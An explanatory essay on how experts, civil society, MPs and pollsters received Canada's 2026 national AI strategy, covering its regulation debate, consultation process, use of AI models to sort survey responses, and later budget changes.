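*Canada Finally Has a National AI Strategy. Experts Hate It* (2026), in the magazine The Walrus, gathered some of the harshest reviews, but its headline overstates them. Maroussia Lévesque, who studies AI governance at Harvard, liked the plans to attract talent and build alliances. Sheldon Fernandez, former head of the Canadian company DarwinAI, praised the diagnosis of Canada's weaknesses but doubted that the government understood how deep the reluctance to adopt AI goes: only one of his company's dozen clients was Canadian.

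Blair Attard-Frost, a political scientist at the University of Alberta, criticizes the federal AI strategy despite holding one of the research chairs it supports. Attard-Frost argues that voluntary certification and private talks with AI companies won't earn the public's trust, because people trust aviation and food safety when clear rules are consistently enforced. Vass Bednar, managing director of the Canadian Shield Institute, makes a similar argument, saying she trusted the plane that took her to Ottawa because it was regulated and went where it was supposed to go.

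The comparison with airliners explains well why literacy courses alone may not create trust. It is less helpful for writing the rules, because an airliner has one main use, while the same AI model can suggest recipes and screen job applicants.

Legal experts disagree about those rules. CIPPIC, a public-interest law clinic, supports much of the spending but calls the strategy "legally thin" and wants a law like the European Union's AI Act. Geist (2026), in *AI for All, Details to Follow*, thinks Canada was right not to copy that act. He would start with a law requiring companies to disclose where they use AI and which works they trained it on. He also praises the strategy's health data projects and support for open-source AI, but calls the result "AI Strategy 1.0".

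Cynthia Khoo, a human rights lawyer, raised a more basic objection, telling The Walrus that the government asked how Canada should adopt AI without first asking whether it should. In her view, learning about AI leads many people to avoid it, and the strategy leaves too little room for that choice. Her objection is fair when it applies to compulsory AI in a school or benefits office, where people can't easily go elsewhere, but it is weaker for a business deciding whether to apply for a loan.

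Danica Pawlick-Potts, a researcher at York University and a member of the Alexis Nakota Sioux First Nation, said the strategy ignores that developers will build much of the infrastructure on treaty land. She supported Chief Sheldon Sunshine's call for a federal review of Wonder Valley, a huge gas-powered data centre planned in Alberta. She spoke for herself, and no national Indigenous organisation appears to have published an assessment of the whole strategy.

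Provincial governments also seem to have said little about it. Quebec was working on its own approach. Ste-Marie told Solomon that, on the day of the hearing, Quebec's labour minister released a guide to using AI in business without spying on workers or replacing them. The foreign press gave the launch some coverage, including a sceptical headline at the American technology site Engadget, *Canada Prime Minister Mark Carney announces questionable national AI strategy* (Campbell, 2026).

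### How has the government answered its critics?

The strategy is "light on timelines and details", according to The Canadian Press' *5 things you need to know about Canada’s new AI strategy* (2026). When Conservative MP Kelly DeRidder asked Solomon for an operational plan, he called the strategy the most detailed in the G7 and said the government would decide on the supercomputer in the fall. He had earlier told Ste-Marie that the strategy has almost 50 action items. But most of the main targets fall due in 2031 or 2034, so they can't be used to tell in 2027 whether a program is running late. ISED says the plan must adapt as technology changes, which is a good reason to revise milestones but not to leave them out.

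The strategy has a full page of expected results, as Solomon told MPs, but it is much less clear how the spending would produce them. When asked how adoption would rise, he first named the Compute Access Fund, which supports companies developing AI products rather than ordinary businesses that want to use them. He attributed the forecast of 250,000 jobs to OECD data on investing in small business, but did not name a study that anyone could check.

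Solomon said openly that the fund's new money tops up an existing program. But he also listed "$1.5 billion through the BDC" and its LIFT program among the strategy's investments. LIFT predates the strategy and is worth $500 million, and he didn't explain where the other $1 billion came from.

**One criticism was that the strategy put promotion ahead of protection.** The Prince Albert Daily Herald opinion piece *Canada's AI strategy reads like old news* contrasts $50 million for safety research with about $2.1 billion for building and spreading AI. Spending is a poor measure of protection, because a strict law can cost far less than a data centre. Solomon's better answer was that the government had introduced online safety and privacy bills within 11 days of the launch. That answered Bednar's complaint that she couldn't judge the plan without seeing the privacy law. However, Parliament had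 passed neither bill by early December, while the Compute Access Fund was already choosing companies to support.

The promised AI agents for students drew several of these complaints. Michael Guglielmin, a Conservative MP, feared that the government would control what a "trusted" agent tells students. Helen Hayes, a researcher at McGill University, told BetaKit that the strategy never defines what makes an AI system trustworthy. Solomon said the project was still in development, that the government would consult the Canadian AI Safety Institute, and that any agent would have to comply with the two new laws. Those laws are not yet in force, so until they are, he will need another way to judge whether an agent is trustworthy.

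Solomon said the preparation included months of round tables with entrepreneurs and Indigenous leaders, as well as the public consultation and the task force. That could explain some of the strategy's delay, but not why the public had so little time to contribute.

### Was the consultation fair?

The strategy came out seven months after the 30-day public consultation closed. By the end of October, more than 160 organisations and individuals had signed *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject “National Sprint” on AI Strategy*, an open letter from BCCLA, a civil liberties group in British Columbia. They asked the government to extend the consultation deadline to 2 February, appoint a more representative task force and rewrite a survey they considered biased towards business.

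In hindsight, the government could have granted the extension without delaying the strategy. Scassa notes in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that the task force's reports, first expected within a month, didn't appear until early February. She argues that short deadlines favour people with time and money. The task force also began with no Black members, and the government added a Black law student only after scholars protested.

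#### Sorting 64,600 answers with AI

About 11,300 participants gave 64,600 answers to 26 questions, according to ISED's *Summary of Inputs* (2026). ISED used survey software to analyse keywords and sentiment, and AI models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to identify themes. Staff checked the results at several stages and aimed to have at least 90 per cent of the answers in the right category. BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* points out that ISED didn't publish its prompts or explain how it judged whether an answer was in the right category.

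A 10 per cent error rate would mean about 6,500 misplaced answers. If the errors were random, they would hardly change the main themes, but they would matter much more if the models tended to file objections to AI under a category like "needs more education". ISED could settle which is the case by publishing a random sample of answers with the categories that people and the models gave them.

Geist (2026), in *An Illusion of Consensus*, used two AI systems to summarize the task force's 32 reports and compared the results with ISED's summary of the experts' advice. He found that ISED had played down disagreements about regulation and left out blunt criticism, such as the view that grants protect weak firms from competition. His own summaries could also contain errors, but anyone can check them against the reports, which ISED published along with the raw survey data. Scassa credits the department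 for publishing this material and thinks doing so should become normal practice.

#### The People's Consultation

Civil society groups boycotted the official process and set up their own. BCCLA's *Civil Society Launches People’s Consultation on AI Today* (2026) invited submissions ranging from notes of neighbourhood discussions to expert papers. The organisers sent these to Carney, Solomon and other ministers on 30 March 2026, in an email that Marita (2026) forwarded to a mailing list. By then the open letter had 275 signatories.

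The government had nine weeks to read the submissions before the launch. Fenwick McKelvey, a Concordia University professor involved in the project, told The Walrus that he doesn't hear the participants' voices in the strategy. Each consultation drew only people who chose to take part, so neither shows what the average Canadian thinks. The People's Consultation was probably the less representative of the two, since it began as a protest, but it reached groups that had refused to answer the government's survey.

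DeRidder had the opposite concern, that foreign companies had too much influence. She noted that Google, Amazon, IBM and Tesla had made submissions. Solomon replied that the companies employ Canadians and that the government had taken "consultation, not dictation".

### Did public opinion move?

The available polls all predate the launch, and none asked about the finished strategy.

- **Leger, 22 to 25 August 2025:** In an online survey of 1,518 people, 85 per cent said governments should regulate AI tools to ensure ethical and safe use, according to CFJC Today's *Poll suggests 85% of Canadians want governments to regulate AI* (2025).
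- **Angus Reid Institute, published 2 June 2026:** 68 per cent wanted government to regulate AI and technology companies heavily "even if doing so slows development", and 16 per cent would leave regulation to the private sector, according to HCAMag's *Can governments ‘heavily regulate' AI and tech companies?*.
- **Ipsos, published the week of the launch:** 67 per cent of Canadians felt nervous about AI and 26 per cent felt excited, Attard-Frost reported in The Walrus.

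The drop in support for regulation from 85 to 68 per cent may come from the wording of the questions. Angus Reid asked about heavy regulation and mentioned a drawback, which would lower support even if nobody had changed their mind. To measure any change since the launch, a pollster would have to repeat one of these questions word for word.

Angus Reid also found that 74 per cent doubted any government could regulate AI quickly enough to keep up. This is awkward for the strategy's critics as well as for Solomon, because even a stronger law may not reassure these people until they have seen it work.

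### What changed by December?

In September, Carney pitched the strategy to global investors in Toronto, and Solomon told the ALL IN conference that "sovereignty is not solitude", much as he had told MPs in June. That message may reassure foreign investors, but it doesn't address Wigdor's worry that Canadians will mostly buy AI from American companies.

Budget 2026 did more to satisfy critics in business. Its tax break for founders and investors gave these critics much of what they wanted, and some people in the technology industry also welcomed the pledge of 500 MW of computing power. The Council of Canadian Innovators had complained in June about the lack of a plan for Canadian companies. That complaint is now partly out of date, though the government still has to work out how the computing guarantees will operate.

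Critics who wanted stronger rules got much less from the budget. Bednar's institute called its commentary "Did the budget forget the internet… again?"
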